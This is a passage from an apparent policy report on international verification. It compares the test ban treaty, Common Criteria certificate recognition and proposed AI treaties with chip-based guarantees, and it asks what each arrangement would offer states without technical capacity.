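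The treaty can enter into force only when 44 named states have ratified it. These states took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. Nine of them have no ratification in force. Of these, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed the treaty, while India, North Korea and Pakistan have not. Russia had ratified it but withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying that it was matching the American position.

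Membership has nevertheless kept growing. CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026) announced the latest ratification, the 179th, in July. By September the treaty had 188 signatories, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026).

In late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume nuclear testing (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for the treaty, said in September 2026 that the United States had taken no active steps towards a test that year but was probably still exploring its options.

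The signatories set up a preparatory commission in November 1996, before the treaty was in force, and its secretariat started work the following March. This early start allowed the monitoring network to develop without waiting for the treaty to take effect. Russia still hosts stations, and the CTBTO held a training programme for Russian operators in Dubna in 2025. China has never ratified the treaty, but one of its infrasound stations was certified that year. The European Leadership Network notes that Israel, also a non-ratifier, hosts three certified facilities. Governments that will not accept a permanent ban still seem willing to help monitor for nuclear tests, perhaps because they want the data themselves.

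The network also offers benefits that don't depend on the ban. Its data support tsunami warnings in 22 countries, and scientists use them to study earthquakes and whales. These uses may have helped attract small states, but the timing doesn't prove it. The Gambia, for instance, ratified in 2022 and received its donated equipment three years later. The network has not led any of the nine missing states to ratify. Several have good sensors of their own, so they had less to gain from it.

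Building the monitoring system before the treaty took effect produced shared data and a community of trained people, but no inspections, executive council or formal way to settle an accusation. This matters most to poorer states. When the shared data are unclear, the United States can use its own satellites, but a state without any would have to rely on inspectors. Voluntary measures might fill part of the gap. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the US nuclear weapons agency, suggested that the United States, Russia and China let one another use radiation detectors to observe certain experiments at their test sites. That would mostly reassure those three countries, and other states would depend on what the three chose to report.

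Much of the trouble comes from the entry-into-force rule, which gives each of 44 states a veto. The drafters wanted every important nuclear state included, and as a result the 35 ratifications from those states have had no legal effect on inspections. A proof treaty could start its shared services just as early and avoid this problem by taking effect among the states that had ratified once they reached a set number.

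## Accepting other countries' security certificates under the Common Criteria

Some countries evaluate the security of computer products and others accept the results, whereas members of the test ban treaty share their recordings and each government interprets them itself. The evaluations follow the Common Criteria, an international standard for describing and testing the security of products such as firewalls, databases and passport chips. This arrangement is probably the closest existing model for mutual recognition in a proof treaty, because the standard's highest levels require formal methods.

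An evaluation starts with the *security target*, a document in which the developer lists the threats a product should resist, the functions that resist them, and assumptions about how customers will use the product. A licensed laboratory examines the product against this document. A national agency then reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Because the developer chooses what to claim, laboratories may have tested two certified firewalls for different things. To make products comparable, developers can follow a *protection profile*, a standard set of requirements for one type of product.

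### Who issues and who accepts

Governments that join the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement agree to accept one another's certificates. *Issuing members* run a certification scheme that the others recognise. *Accepting members* recognise these certificates but issue none under the arrangement. In January 2026 the Common Criteria portal listed 18 countries in each class.

| Class | In the European Union | Elsewhere |
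|---|---|---|
| Issuing | France, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Spain, Sweden | Australia, Canada, India, Japan, Malaysia, Norway, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, Turkey, United States |
| Accepting | Austria, Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Greece, Hungary, Slovakia | Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Israel, Jordan, New Zealand, Pakistan, Ukraine, United Kingdom |

A country's wealth does not determine its class. Austria, Denmark and Israel could afford laboratories but rely on those of other countries, while India and Malaysia issue certificates. Countries also move between the classes in both directions, which the NPT does not allow. Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019. Its cybersecurity agency explained in Common Criteria's *News and Events* that evaluating individual products mattered less than it used to and that few British developers wanted certificates.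 New Zealand, which had shared a scheme with Australia, stopped issuing in 2021 because it was doing little of the work.

Most of the poorest countries have not joined the arrangement. Ethiopia is the only African member, and no Latin American country belongs. One reason may be that a state loses little by staying out, since it can still buy the same certified products and read the public reports on them. States outside the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, faced a trade ban.

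### Seven levels, with proofs at the top

The standard has seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. They measure how thoroughly the evaluators examined a product, so a high level for a narrow claim can be less useful to a buyer than a lower level for a broad one.

| Level | Official description | Formal methods |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | None |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | None |
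| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | None |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | None |
| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested | Structured notation, no proofs |
| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | Mathematical model of the security policy |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | Also a formal specification and high-level design |

At EAL6, the developer must prove that the model of the security policy is consistent. At EAL7, the developer must also prove that the high-level design agrees with the specification. Neither level requires a proof about the code itself, so EAL7 can require less than the seL4 team proved.

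Products at EAL7 tend to be small. They include several data diodes, which let data through in only one direction, and ProvenCore, an operating system kernel from the French company Prove & Run. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, certified ProvenCore in May 2019 (ANSSI, 2019). The best-documented EAL7 product is part of a Thales smart card.

### What Thales proved about a smart card

A card in a passport or wallet may hold several applications from different organisations. The software that runs them, called a Java Card virtual machine, must stop one application from reading or changing another's data. *Retrospective on Formal Verification of a JavaCard Virtual Machine with Frama-C* (Djoudi and Kosmatov, 2024) describes how Thales proved that its virtual machine does this.

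The engineers worked directly on the C code, using a French toolset called Frama-C. Next to each function they wrote annotations that state what must be true before and after it runs. They also wrote about 50 general rules, for example that only the owner of an object can write to its data. A program copied each rule to every place in the code where it applied, which produced some 700,000 more lines of annotation. Frama-C turned the code and annotations into about 80,000 small mathematical tasks. Automatic provers solved 99% of them, and the rest needed scripts to guide the provers.

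The code came to about 8,000 lines, close to the size of seL4, with 40,000 lines of annotation written by hand. This was five lines of annotation per line of code, compared with 23 lines of proof for seL4. The ratio was lower partly because Thales used automatic provers and partly because it aimed to prove only isolation between applications, which is one of several things such software has to get right. The work ran from 2020 to 2024, and rerunning all the proofs took about five hours. The presentation doesn't give the cost. Thales also needed help from the public research institute CEA-List, which extended Frama-C to handle code of this size, according to CEA-List's *Towards the formal certification of security products*. Thales advanced from an EAL6 certificate in 2022 to an EAL7 certificate.

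In February 2026, ANSSI issued a five-year EAL7 certificate for a recent version (ANSSI, 2026). The certificate covers only the interpreter, the part that executes the applications' instructions. The agency had already certified the wider platform at EAL6.

The certificate also depends on what customers do. Anyone who later adds an application to the card must follow Thales's development guide, and the authorities that approve applications must apply it too. A government that puts its own software on such a card therefore needs someone who can check that software, even though France has evaluated the card.

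### Why an EAL7 certificate counts as EAL2

Under the recognition arrangement, the other members need only accept this EAL7 certificate as evidence of EAL2, which involves no formal methods.

The limit used to be higher. *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, published by Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI, explains that under the 2000 text members recognised certificates up to EAL4 and treated higher results as EAL4. In September 2014, 26 governments adopted a new text that lowered the general limit to EAL2. Products could still be recognised up to EAL4 if they followed a *collaborative protection profile*, which governments, companies and laboratories write together and the members' management committee endorses. The new limits applied to all new certificates after a transition that ended in September 2017. Because even these profiles stop at EAL4,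 no certificate can now be recognised by the whole group for a formal proof.

According to the 2014 announcement, also in the Common Criteria news archive, the governments wanted to make ordinary products more secure without raising their prices or delaying their sale. They also wanted comparable and reproducible results. Firms had been paying to certify the same product several times against slightly different national requirements, and common profiles were meant to end that.

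High-level evaluations are hard to compare because the members' shared evaluation manual doesn't cover everything that EAL7 requires. For the parts it leaves out, the Grenoble laboratory that examined the Thales card used its own methods, which ANSSI approved. Another country's laboratory might have judged the same proof differently, particularly on how well the formal model represents the real product. A proof treaty would need an agreed method for those judgements before its members could be expected to accept each other's certificates in full.

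The cap applies to the tougher attack testing at higher levels as well as to formal proof. It sets only the minimum recognition that members must give, and any government may give an EAL7 certificate full credit when it buys passports. Such voluntary trust probably favours agencies with long reputations, so a new issuing member stands to lose more from the cap than France does. When India certified a router at EAL3 in 2020, for instance, no other member had to treat it as more than EAL2.

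The EAL2 limit on recognition may lead firms to have the same product certified twice. TÜV Rheinland (2018) certified a Dutch data diode at EAL7 under the Netherlands' scheme and printed the limit on the certificate. Common Criteria's *Certified Products* (2024) shows that two years later the diode also had a Singaporean certificate, at EAL4 with extra attack testing. The Israeli company Waterfall obtained certificates for one of its security gateways from the Netherlands in March 2023 and from Singapore in May, at the same level. The list doesn't give the firms' reasons for certifying in two countries, but Singapore had no duty to recognise either Dutch certificate above EAL2.

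### Fuller recognition inside Europe

A group of European countries went further in a separate agreement known as SOG-IS. Under it, they recognise each other's certificates up to EAL4 for most products, which is the limit on the Dutch diode's certificate, and up to EAL7 for smart cards and similar devices. European agencies and laboratories had evaluated many such cards and written common guides for rating attacks on them. ANSSI notes that the rating scale for smart cards is stricter than the standard one. The countries that recognised more of each other's evaluations had first agreed in more detail on how to carry them out.

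The European Union is replacing SOG-IS with a scheme called EUCC, which has applied since February 2025. EU law requires every member state to recognise EUCC certificates. The scheme still uses the Common Criteria but sorts products into two levels, "substantial" and "high". According to the copy of the regulation on Glama, the level depends on how strong an attacker the laboratory imitated in its tests. A product can therefore reach "high" without formal proof, although the certificate also records the more detailed components of the evaluation.

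Both systems were in use in 2026. ANSSI, the French agency, updates its product catalogue monthly and lists valid certificates from both SOG-IS and EUCC. The sec-certs database includes an EUCC certificate from April 2026 for L4Re, a German kernel similar in purpose to seL4, at EAL4 with an added requirement for fixing flaws. The worldwide arrangement continues alongside the EU scheme. CSEC, the Swedish certification body, has published procedures for operating under both, based on a document that the worldwide group adopted in March 2025.

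States without laboratories have to recognise certificates at one of two levels. Bangladesh and Cyprus joined the worldwide arrangement as accepting members within a month of each other in 2025. Cyprus, as an EU member, has to recognise a new French smart card certificate at its full level, while Bangladesh has to recognise it only up to the worldwide limit and must decide for itself whether to trust any assurance above that.

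### How India became an issuer

India joined the arrangement as an accepting member and became its seventeenth issuing member on 30 August 2013, when the management committee voted to admit its scheme. A year later it hosted the group's annual conference in New Delhi, where the members announced their reform.

To qualify, a country needs accredited laboratories and a certification body, and must show that they work. In what is called shadow certification, experts from existing issuing members watch the candidate evaluate and certify a real product. In India, a directorate of the electronics ministry runs the scheme. The Common Criteria product list of June 2024 includes certificates from the Indian scheme for routers made by the American company Cisco (2019), a router from the state telecommunications research centre C-DOT (2020), and an Indian company's disk-wiping program (2023). A foreign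 manufacturer's use of the scheme is a fair sign that it works.

None of these products came near EAL6. India showed that it could run ordinary evaluations, which are much less demanding than assessing a formal proof. Because the limit was lowered in 2014, issuing status is also evidence of less ability now than when India earned it. South Korea, an issuing member with a large electronics industry, is in a similar position at the top levels. Samsung obtained EAL6 certificates for several smart card chips in 2024, all from France.

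Other countries have followed India's route from accepting certificates to issuing them. Poland took a little over four years and Qatar almost seven. Money alone doesn't guarantee success. Singapore's agency withdrew from the arrangement in June 2015 because it could not staff the work to a standard it considered satisfactory. The country returned a year later as an accepting member and began issuing in January 2019. For a proof treaty, these dates suggest allowing roughly three to seven years for a state that already has engineers and a budget. A poorer state would probably need longer, and specifications for AI systems are less settled than those for firewalls.

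### China and the exemption for secrets

China, Russia and Brazil belong to neither class. China has its own version of the standard and its own certification system. But the arrangement restricts only who may issue certificates, not whose products may receive them, so Chinese companies can apply abroad. Huawei obtained certificates for database and storage products from Spain and the Netherlands between 2021 and 2022, one of them at EAL4. If a proof treaty allowed it, an AI developer in a non-member state could likewise seek a certificate from a member. This would bring more systems under the rules but give the developer's own government less reason to join.

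Certification has not ended the political argument over Huawei. Several members of the arrangement have restricted its equipment in their telephone networks because they worry about what the Chinese government could make the company do later, which evaluating one version of a product can't show.

Members also have a formal exemption for products that would protect classified information. Under the original text of the arrangement, on the Common Criteria portal, each member "should recognise" the others' certificates but may refuse them for that use only, and the 2014 text keeps the exemption. It is valuable to a country like France, which can order its own evaluation instead. An accepting member with no laboratory can refuse too, but it would then have to go without the product, use it untested or ask an ally for help.

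Negotiators of a proof requirement would almost certainly face demands for a similar exemption, since few governments would show a foreign certifier the AI systems they use for intelligence work. It would be important to keep the new exemption as narrow as the existing one, because if a state could declare any system secret, the requirement would bind mainly states with nothing they could plausibly classify.

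### The bargain for an accepting state

The main benefit is avoiding duplicate work. If an evaluation costs $200,000, a firm that had to repeat it in all 36 member countries would pay $7.2 million and would probably skip the smaller markets. With one accepted certificate, a ministry in Jordan or Ethiopia can choose from much the same products as one in Germany and pays for the evaluation only through the product's price. It also has little reason to fear losing access, and far less than a state that relies on a single supplier of reactor fuel. If a policy change in France stopped new certificates there, products already in use would keep working and 17 other countries could issue new ones.

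Members that accept certificates without issuing them still have a formal say in the standards. When Britain stopped issuing certificates, it said it would keep helping to write protection profiles. But influence requires experts who can attend the meetings and argue the details. In 2014 each group drafting a profile had participants from about ten of the 26 member nations and from 10 to 20 companies. A state with nobody to send gets requirements designed around other countries' networks and threats. This may be tolerable for a firewall, since attackers use much the same methods everywhere. It would be a more serious problem in a proof treaty, where the specification determines which harms count.

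The accepting state also gives up most of its ability to check the product's security. The laboratory sent its detailed report on the Thales card to ANSSI, and other governments see only a short public summary. Manufacturers treat the security methods of smart cards as trade secrets, so a government that buys the card gets neither the proof nor the code and cannot verify the proof for itself.

In 2017, researchers led by a team at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found that chips from the German company Infineon generated weak cryptographic keys, even though the chips had passed high-level Common Criteria evaluations. Estonia, which relied on these evaluations, had to suspend the digital certificates on some 760,000 identity cards until their holders updated them. The Czech Republic issues no Common Criteria certificates under the arrangement, but it had a university group able to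 find a flaw that the official evaluators had missed. A state that accepts other countries' certificates and cannot afford a national laboratory might still be able to pay for such a group.

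## Proposed AI treaties that trade access for restraint

Governments that accept Common Criteria certificates gain little and give up little. Several researchers have proposed AI treaties in which states would gain and give up more. Members would regulate or limit AI at home in exchange for computing power, the use of advanced models, or a market for their own AI products. None of these proposals has become a treaty. They differ in how easily a supplier could take back what it gave and in how members would treat states that refuse to join.

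### What there is to share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes three things a supplier can share: the inputs to AI development, finished AI systems, or money. The inputs are computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of how to train models. Finished systems can reach users through an app, an interface that other software can call (an API), or a download. The money could come from company profits or tax revenue.

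What a country keeps if it falls out with its supplier depends on which of these offers it accepted. Rented computing power in a foreign data centre is among the easiest to withdraw. Dennis and colleagues see it as an advantage that a cloud provider can adjust the amount as a project's needs change, but the same flexibility lets the provider cut off access. Chips in a local building, a downloaded model and money already spent all stay where they are. Trained people can leave, and reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022.

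Access can also be worth little even while it lasts. About a third of the world's people lack a reliable internet connection, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37% were online in 2023. At the start of 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, or $240 a year, which is more than a fifth of the average income in a low-income country. A treaty that only permitted such a country to buy AI services would change little there.

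Some donors want economic growth in poorer countries, some want those countries to be able to build and regulate AI themselves, and some want allies or compliance with safety rules. A donor interested in growth can send money, but a government that wants compliance has a reason to prefer access it can withdraw, because the threat of withdrawal enforces the condition. Dennis and colleagues warn that a sudden withdrawal could leave a country more vulnerable than if it had never received anything. They also mention subtler kinds of dependence, for example through terms that forbid the recipient to develop competing models or require it to use the donor's cloud service.

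### Certifying countries instead of products

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a body that would certify whole countries. To qualify, a country would have to adopt laws that meet international minimum standards and show that it can enforce them. In one version, the country would license data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips, firms that train models with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and the development and deployment of those models.

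Members would refuse to import goods made even partly with AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to export chips and other inputs to such countries. Certification would therefore mainly give a country access to markets, although the organization or a sister body would also be responsible for sharing safe AI technology.

For a state with little technical capacity, the most useful part is monitoring as a service. The organization would inspect firms at the request of the government responsible for them, and the government would keep the power to punish violations. A small country would then not have to pay to build a technical agency and update it whenever the standards change. There is a precedent in aviation. After the International Civil Aviation Organization audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there, and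 France, Britain and Singapore provided courses.

In aviation, the United States also runs its own assessments of whether other countries meet the international standards, and it can bar a country's airlines based on the results. Trager and colleagues similarly expect certification to be necessary but not sufficient for buying advanced chips, because exporters would still apply other criteria. A country could thus comply fully with the treaty and still be unable to buy the chips.

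The plan addresses weak enforcement by requiring every member to write the trade restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. Normally governments must find the political will to punish a state that breaks an agreement, and each would rather leave that to the others. Under the plan, punishment would happen by default, and members would have to act together to prevent it. However, the arrangement could unravel quickly if a few large markets left.

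Certifying countries also makes trade bans easier to enforce. A bridge design carries no trace of the AI system that helped produce it, but a customs officer can see which country it came from. However, an engineer in a certified country could still use an uncertified model over the internet, and software is harder to control than physical goods, as noted in the proposal.

National regulators would oversee the most advanced firms, mainly to keep the firms' technical secrets from international inspectors. American officials would inspect American companies, while a poorer state might have to admit foreign inspectors. But both sets of inspectors would apply the same published standards, and a state could switch from foreign to domestic inspection by building its own agency. The plan covers only civilian AI, not systems that governments build for their armies and intelligence services.

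### Two plans that depend on chips

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), named after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace, proposes three commitments. Members would regulate the most advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely, and keep non-members from undercutting them. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core, because they contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. Most states willing to accept all three commitments could join.

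O'Keefe would let each recipient choose from benefits including subsidised use of models, help with adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, training, and cash. He also wants recipients to help write the terms from the beginning. Many people in poorer countries feel that the International Atomic Energy Agency's aid programmes fell short of their promises, and China may offer technology with fewer conditions.

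A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut it off from advanced AI hardware and software. The supplier also faces a risk, because a state could accept chips and model weights and then leave with them. O'Keefe concludes that sharing has to empower the recipient and also be robust to its defection, and that the plan may depend on finding tools that meet both conditions.

Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligent AI, possibly for decades, because they believe that superintelligent AI built with present methods would probably destroy humanity. Members could keep using existing AI and developing narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. The United States and China would lead, and other states might receive security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

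The limits would apply to developers much smaller than the largest companies. According to MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026, a training run of more than 10^22 operations would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. A university in Nairobi would need this approval to train a medium-sized model in Swahili. Any training above 10^24 operations would be illegal, as would further training of a finished model above 10^23. Members would also have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own that many.

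An executive council would run the agreement by unanimous decision, with the United States and China as its only initial members. Other signatories could request inspections and would supply staff for the division that updates the research restrictions, but they could not approve amendments. A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice. During that time the council could act to ensure that the state didn't keep the means to build superintelligence, and the state would have to cooperate. This exit rule guards against a known weakness of the NPT, which lets a member prepare legally and then withdraw, but under it a disappointed member could lose equipment by leaving.

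| Proposal | Leaders | What members get | What they accept | Treatment of outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | A new organization, perhaps begun by a few states | Market access, monitoring on request | Licensing laws that meet common standards | Import bans, possibly no chips |
| O'Keefe | The United States and its allies | A choice of models, computing, training or cash | Safety regulation and export controls | No advanced chips or large-scale cloud computing |
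| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China | Existing AI, infrastructure for permitted uses | A halt to larger training runs, monitored chips | No chips, sanctions, force as a last resort |

### Would a small state join?

A government might weigh such an offer roughly as follows. Let a be the value of the promised access, r the chance that the supplier withdraws it, s the extra safety the state gains by joining, c the cost of complying, and o the value of staying out. The state joins if

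a(1 − r) + s − c > o

Suppose, for illustration, that a is 10, r is 0.3, s is 2, c is 4 and o is 5, in arbitrary units. The left side is 7 + 2 − 4 = 5, which equals the value of staying out, so the state is indifferent. If the supplier makes the same offer more reliable, cutting the chance of withdrawal to 0.1, the left side rises to 7 and the state joins.

Good downloadable models raise o because a state can run them without signing anything. The closer they come to the best commercial models, the less a state gives up by refusing. With the other values fixed, the table gives the chance of withdrawal at which the state would be indifferent.

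| Value of staying out | Break-even chance of withdrawal |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 30% |
| 6 | 20% |
| 7 | 10% |
| 8 | 0% |

If staying out is worth more than 8, even a perfectly reliable promise would fail. Ordinary commerce has the same effect. Dennis and colleagues note that in January 2025, OpenAI excluded only seven UN members, and parts of Ukraine, from ChatGPT. A treaty that offered the same product to the rest of the world would give them nothing new unless it also cut off states that refused to join.

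Denying chips to outsiders would make staying out less attractive, because a downloaded model is of limited use to a country that cannot buy machines to run it on. If a chip embargo lowered the value of staying out from 5 to 3, as it might, the state would join even if it thought there was a 45% chance of losing access later. A coalition can therefore get states to join either by making its promise of access more reliable or by making refusal worse for them. The second way is easier for the coalition, but states that sign because they have little choice may leave when another supplier appears.

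The calculation leaves out the damage that Dennis and colleagues fear from a sudden withdrawal. Suppose hospitals and tax offices have come to rely on the system by then, and losing it does 5 worth of damage beyond the lost access. With r at 0.3, the expected damage is 1.5, so the value of joining falls to 3.5 and the state stays out. It would break even at a 20% chance of withdrawal instead of 30%. A downloadable model that the treaty allowed members to keep as a backup would reduce the loss from a withdrawal. A proof requirement might rule out the backup, though, because nobody would have proved that it met the specification.

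The safety gain, s, is also easy to overstate. If the large AI powers restrain themselves, a small country becomes safer whether or not it has signed, so s should include only the gain that depends on its own signature. If s is zero, the state in the example would need the chance of withdrawal to be below 10%.

Buying from several suppliers would reduce a country's chance of losing access. If two suppliers each had an independent 30% chance of withdrawing, and either could meet the country's needs alone, the chance of losing both would be 9%. But treaties that coordinate export controls would weaken this protection. Trager and colleagues recommend borrowing a rule from existing export control groups that stops a buyer refused by one member from turning to another. The rule makes sense against a state that is building something dangerous, but it would also cut a compliant state off from both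 suppliers if one refused it over a political quarrel.

### Models that a supplier cannot take back

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a report that ARIA commissioned, offers a more technical approach to revocable access. It proposes adding a second processor to each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant casing. This *guarantee processor* could produce trustworthy reports of what the chip has been used for and block any computation that broke a set of rules.

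A developer could then place a model on another country's chips under controls that prevent anyone from copying the weights or removing the safeguards. The recipient could run the model in private. In principle, this gives both sides what O'Keefe is looking for. A recipient that left the treaty could still use the model but not copy or alter it, and a supplier that changed its mind could not take the model back or switch it off.

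The protection applies only to models already delivered. Aarne and Petrie also consider a rule that would bar a developer from using a new model before sharing it with others, but they think this is technically difficult without a trusted third party to hold the model. They expect governments would have to enforce sharing by ordinary political means. A supplier could therefore honour every past delivery but stop sharing new models, and a model can go out of date within months.

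#### Who signs the rules

The rules would need to change as AI developed. In the basic design, a chip would accept an update only if every member of a small group of *approvers* had signed it. The approvers would probably be major states or blocs, each with a veto. Aarne and Petrie recognise that smaller states would have little reason to join on those terms, and suggest that these states could act together as one more approver. Their bloc would have far more authority than an accepting member has under the Common Criteria. It could stop the large powers from tightening the rules against it, although a single country would still have to persuade the rest of the bloc.

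Each update would also expire, for example after three months, and a chip without a valid update would lock, so nobody could keep using old rules. This reintroduces the risk of withdrawal. If the approvers disagreed and signed no update, every chip could stop working, including those running a model that nobody was supposed to be able to take back.

The remedy is to let some of the approvers extend the current rules when they cannot all agree on new ones. It is hard to choose how many signatures an extension should need. If it needs two out of three, any two approvers could refuse to sign and make demands of the third. Requiring only one signature would prevent this, but an approver could then agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres.

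A small state would be better protected if its chips kept a permanent minimum of function when the rules expired. For instance, they might always allow small computations and run models that the approvers had once accepted as safe. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights but say it would be very difficult to build into early versions.

#### Who makes the hardware

These guarantees fail if the chip's maker has built in a backdoor. Two rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor for the same device, and the device would shut down if the processors disagreed. A secret weakness in one processor would then be useless without a matching weakness in the other. Aarne and Petrie write that states outside both blocs could also rely on the device, as long as they trust the blocs not to collude.

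The proposed treaties would require a lot from rival states, but rivals can share an interest in keeping other states behind them, as the nuclear powers have under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

An open design would reduce the need for trust. The processor's software and logical design are well suited to checking after the fact, and Aarne and Petrie name seL4 among the open-source projects that might supply parts. The casing is much less suited to formal verification, so inspectors would have to watch the factories and take finished devices apart. If they examined one device in every 1,000, and someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one of those. If someone had tampered with only 100, the chance would be under 10%.

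A flaw discovered later in the rules could be worse than having no rules. A state that found a way around them could remove the limits on its own chips and refuse to sign the fix, while its rivals' chips stayed restricted. Partly for this reason, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement would probably be more stable if the chips only reported violations and governments decided how to respond. But the shared signatures that would give smaller states a lasting say are part of the version with binding rules.

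The stability calculation covers two great powers. It assigns a value of 1 to a stable agreement and 1.5 to winning an AI race, and assumes a 10% chance that a race ends in catastrophe. The expected value of breaking the agreement is then 1.5 × 0.9 × the power's chance of winning, which is less than the value of keeping it as long as that chance is below 74%. If winning were worth 2, the limit would drop to about 56%. The model leaves out states with no hope of winning, but they also depend on the agreement's stability because its collapse would probably end their access too.

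### Three objections

All these plans borrow something from nuclear treaties, and O'Keefe admits that the comparison is imperfect. AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, which makes access a more attractive offer than peaceful nuclear explosions were, but also makes denial much harsher. Few people notice when a country cannot buy an enrichment plant, but a country without AI chips could fall behind in medicine, education and most kinds of office work. The objection therefore applies mainly to embargoes. It applies less to the proposal by Trager and colleagues, whose main models are aviation, shipping and the rules against money laundering.

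Scher and colleagues would let members run AI models but restrict the training of new ones, much as nuclear suppliers have sold reactor fuel while discouraging enrichment. The drafters may not welcome this similarity, because members of the NPT have argued about that distinction for decades. The AI treaty would at least apply the restriction to the leading powers, since the United States and China would also have to stop large training runs.

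The second objection is that states will not stay in an agreement they have no power over. Wiaterek and Snoeij point out in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (2025) that inequalities already shape how AI is developed and governed, and that rivalry between the United States and China affects who benefits. An executive council of those two countries would make that inequality part of the treaty. Scher and colleagues reply that an agreement with few decision-makers can adapt faster, and that the structure reflects which states hold power.

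The NPT's record suggests that members without authority stay in a treaty, as they have for more than fifty years, but become hard to lead. That might be tolerable in a treaty that seldom changes, but an AI treaty would need its members to promptly accept new technical limits every few months. Trager and colleagues propose a board with seats for states with and without advanced AI industries, with more influence for the most advanced states so that they join. A collective veto for smaller states would give them more authority but slow decisions when a new danger appears.

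The third objection is that sharing AI spreads the danger the treaty is meant to contain. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggests a public-private partnership to bring advanced AI to countries that lack it. It adds, more speculatively, that access could encourage states to join a safety regime. It also notes that the same general-purpose model could serve a clinic or a weapons programme, which might limit what the partnership could share. Dennis and colleagues cite theoretical work in which shared technology brings a lagging state close enough to the leader that it decides to race after all.

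The danger depends on what is shared. Money and narrow tools for farming or health care add little to it, and a supplier can monitor how people use a model that it hosts. Chips and general-purpose weights add much more. But hosted models are also the easiest to withdraw, so the access that worries suppliers less gives recipients the least protection. Models that anyone can already download weaken the objection somewhat, because withholding a model that is no better than those makes nobody safer.

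### Which plans could carry a proof requirement

Trager and colleagues' plan would need the fewest changes. It already includes deployment licences, and a country could require a checked proof before licensing certain systems, starting with controllers for power grids or water supplies. The monitoring service could run the proof checker for governments that had no one to do it. It would also have to help them measure their own grids and set their own limits, because a common minimum standard would not reflect local conditions.

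Chips with built-in rules could enforce the requirement, much as Tegmark and Omohundro imagined in 2023. Aarne and Petrie explain that a chip cannot detect malicious use, because the harm usually depends on what people do with the result of a computation. A chip could more easily check whether a program came with a valid proof, since that check doesn't depend on the user's intentions. The difficulty is deciding who signs the specification. If every approver had to sign each one, a country with fragile equipment would need foreign permission to set a stricter limit. The approvers could instead sign a common minimum and let each state add to it.

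*Chips for Peace* is a poor fit for now because its safety rules are for general-purpose models with dangerous capabilities, and nobody can yet write the specification needed to prove such models safe. But O'Keefe leaves the content of the standards open, and the benefits offered could include training in specification and auditing.

Proofs are unnecessary during the halt proposed by Scher and colleagues, because their draft limits the amount of computation regardless of what the resulting system is like. Proofs might matter when members considered ending the halt. The suggested conditions for ending it include a research field with years of success in solving alignment problems and broad agreement that its methods work, and machine-checked proofs could be part of the evidence. Under the draft's voting rules, the United States and China would decide whether the evidence was good enough, and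 every other member would have to wait for their decision.

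## Open proof tools and a shared checking service

A state that joined any of these treaties would have to trust the governments and companies that hold the chips, the models or the votes. A state that receives a proof can take less on trust, because it can check the proof itself. If a foreign firm sells a grid controller with a proof, engineers in the buyer's energy ministry can run the check on their own computers. They can still do so if the firm goes bankrupt or its government stops exports, because the ministry keeps its copy of the proof.

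The ministry needs the proof checker, the specification and the world model. Without the checker, it has only the supplier's word that the check succeeded. Without the specification, it doesn't know what was proved about the controller. Without the world model, it cannot notice that a coefficient set to 0.5 should be 0.7 for its own grid.

### ARIA's open toolkit

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme is building an open-source toolkit for describing systems mathematically and checking proofs about them. Ammann divides the work into four parts. The last column of the table lists possible uses of each part for a state without verification capacity.

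| Part | What it should provide | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Common languages for world models, specifications and certificates | Comparing models from different suppliers |
| Infrastructure | Storage and fast checking for very large proofs | Rechecking only what an update changed |
| Interaction | Ways for people to write and audit specifications with AI help | Finding hidden assumptions in a foreign specification |
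| Social questions | Fair ways to choose acceptable risks, and proofs that outsiders can rely on | Grounds for accepting or refusing a foreign proof |

Engineers describe different systems in different mathematical languages, such as differential equations or Petri nets (diagrams of how a process moves between states). The theory teams listed in ARIA's *Funded projects* are looking for a single framework that covers all of these languages.

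The toolkit won't supply the world models. In one project that Ammann's programme funded, a start-up called HASH interviewed more than 80 people in the drug industry to model its supply chains. A health ministry that wanted a proof about its own vaccine deliveries would have to do similar fieldwork.

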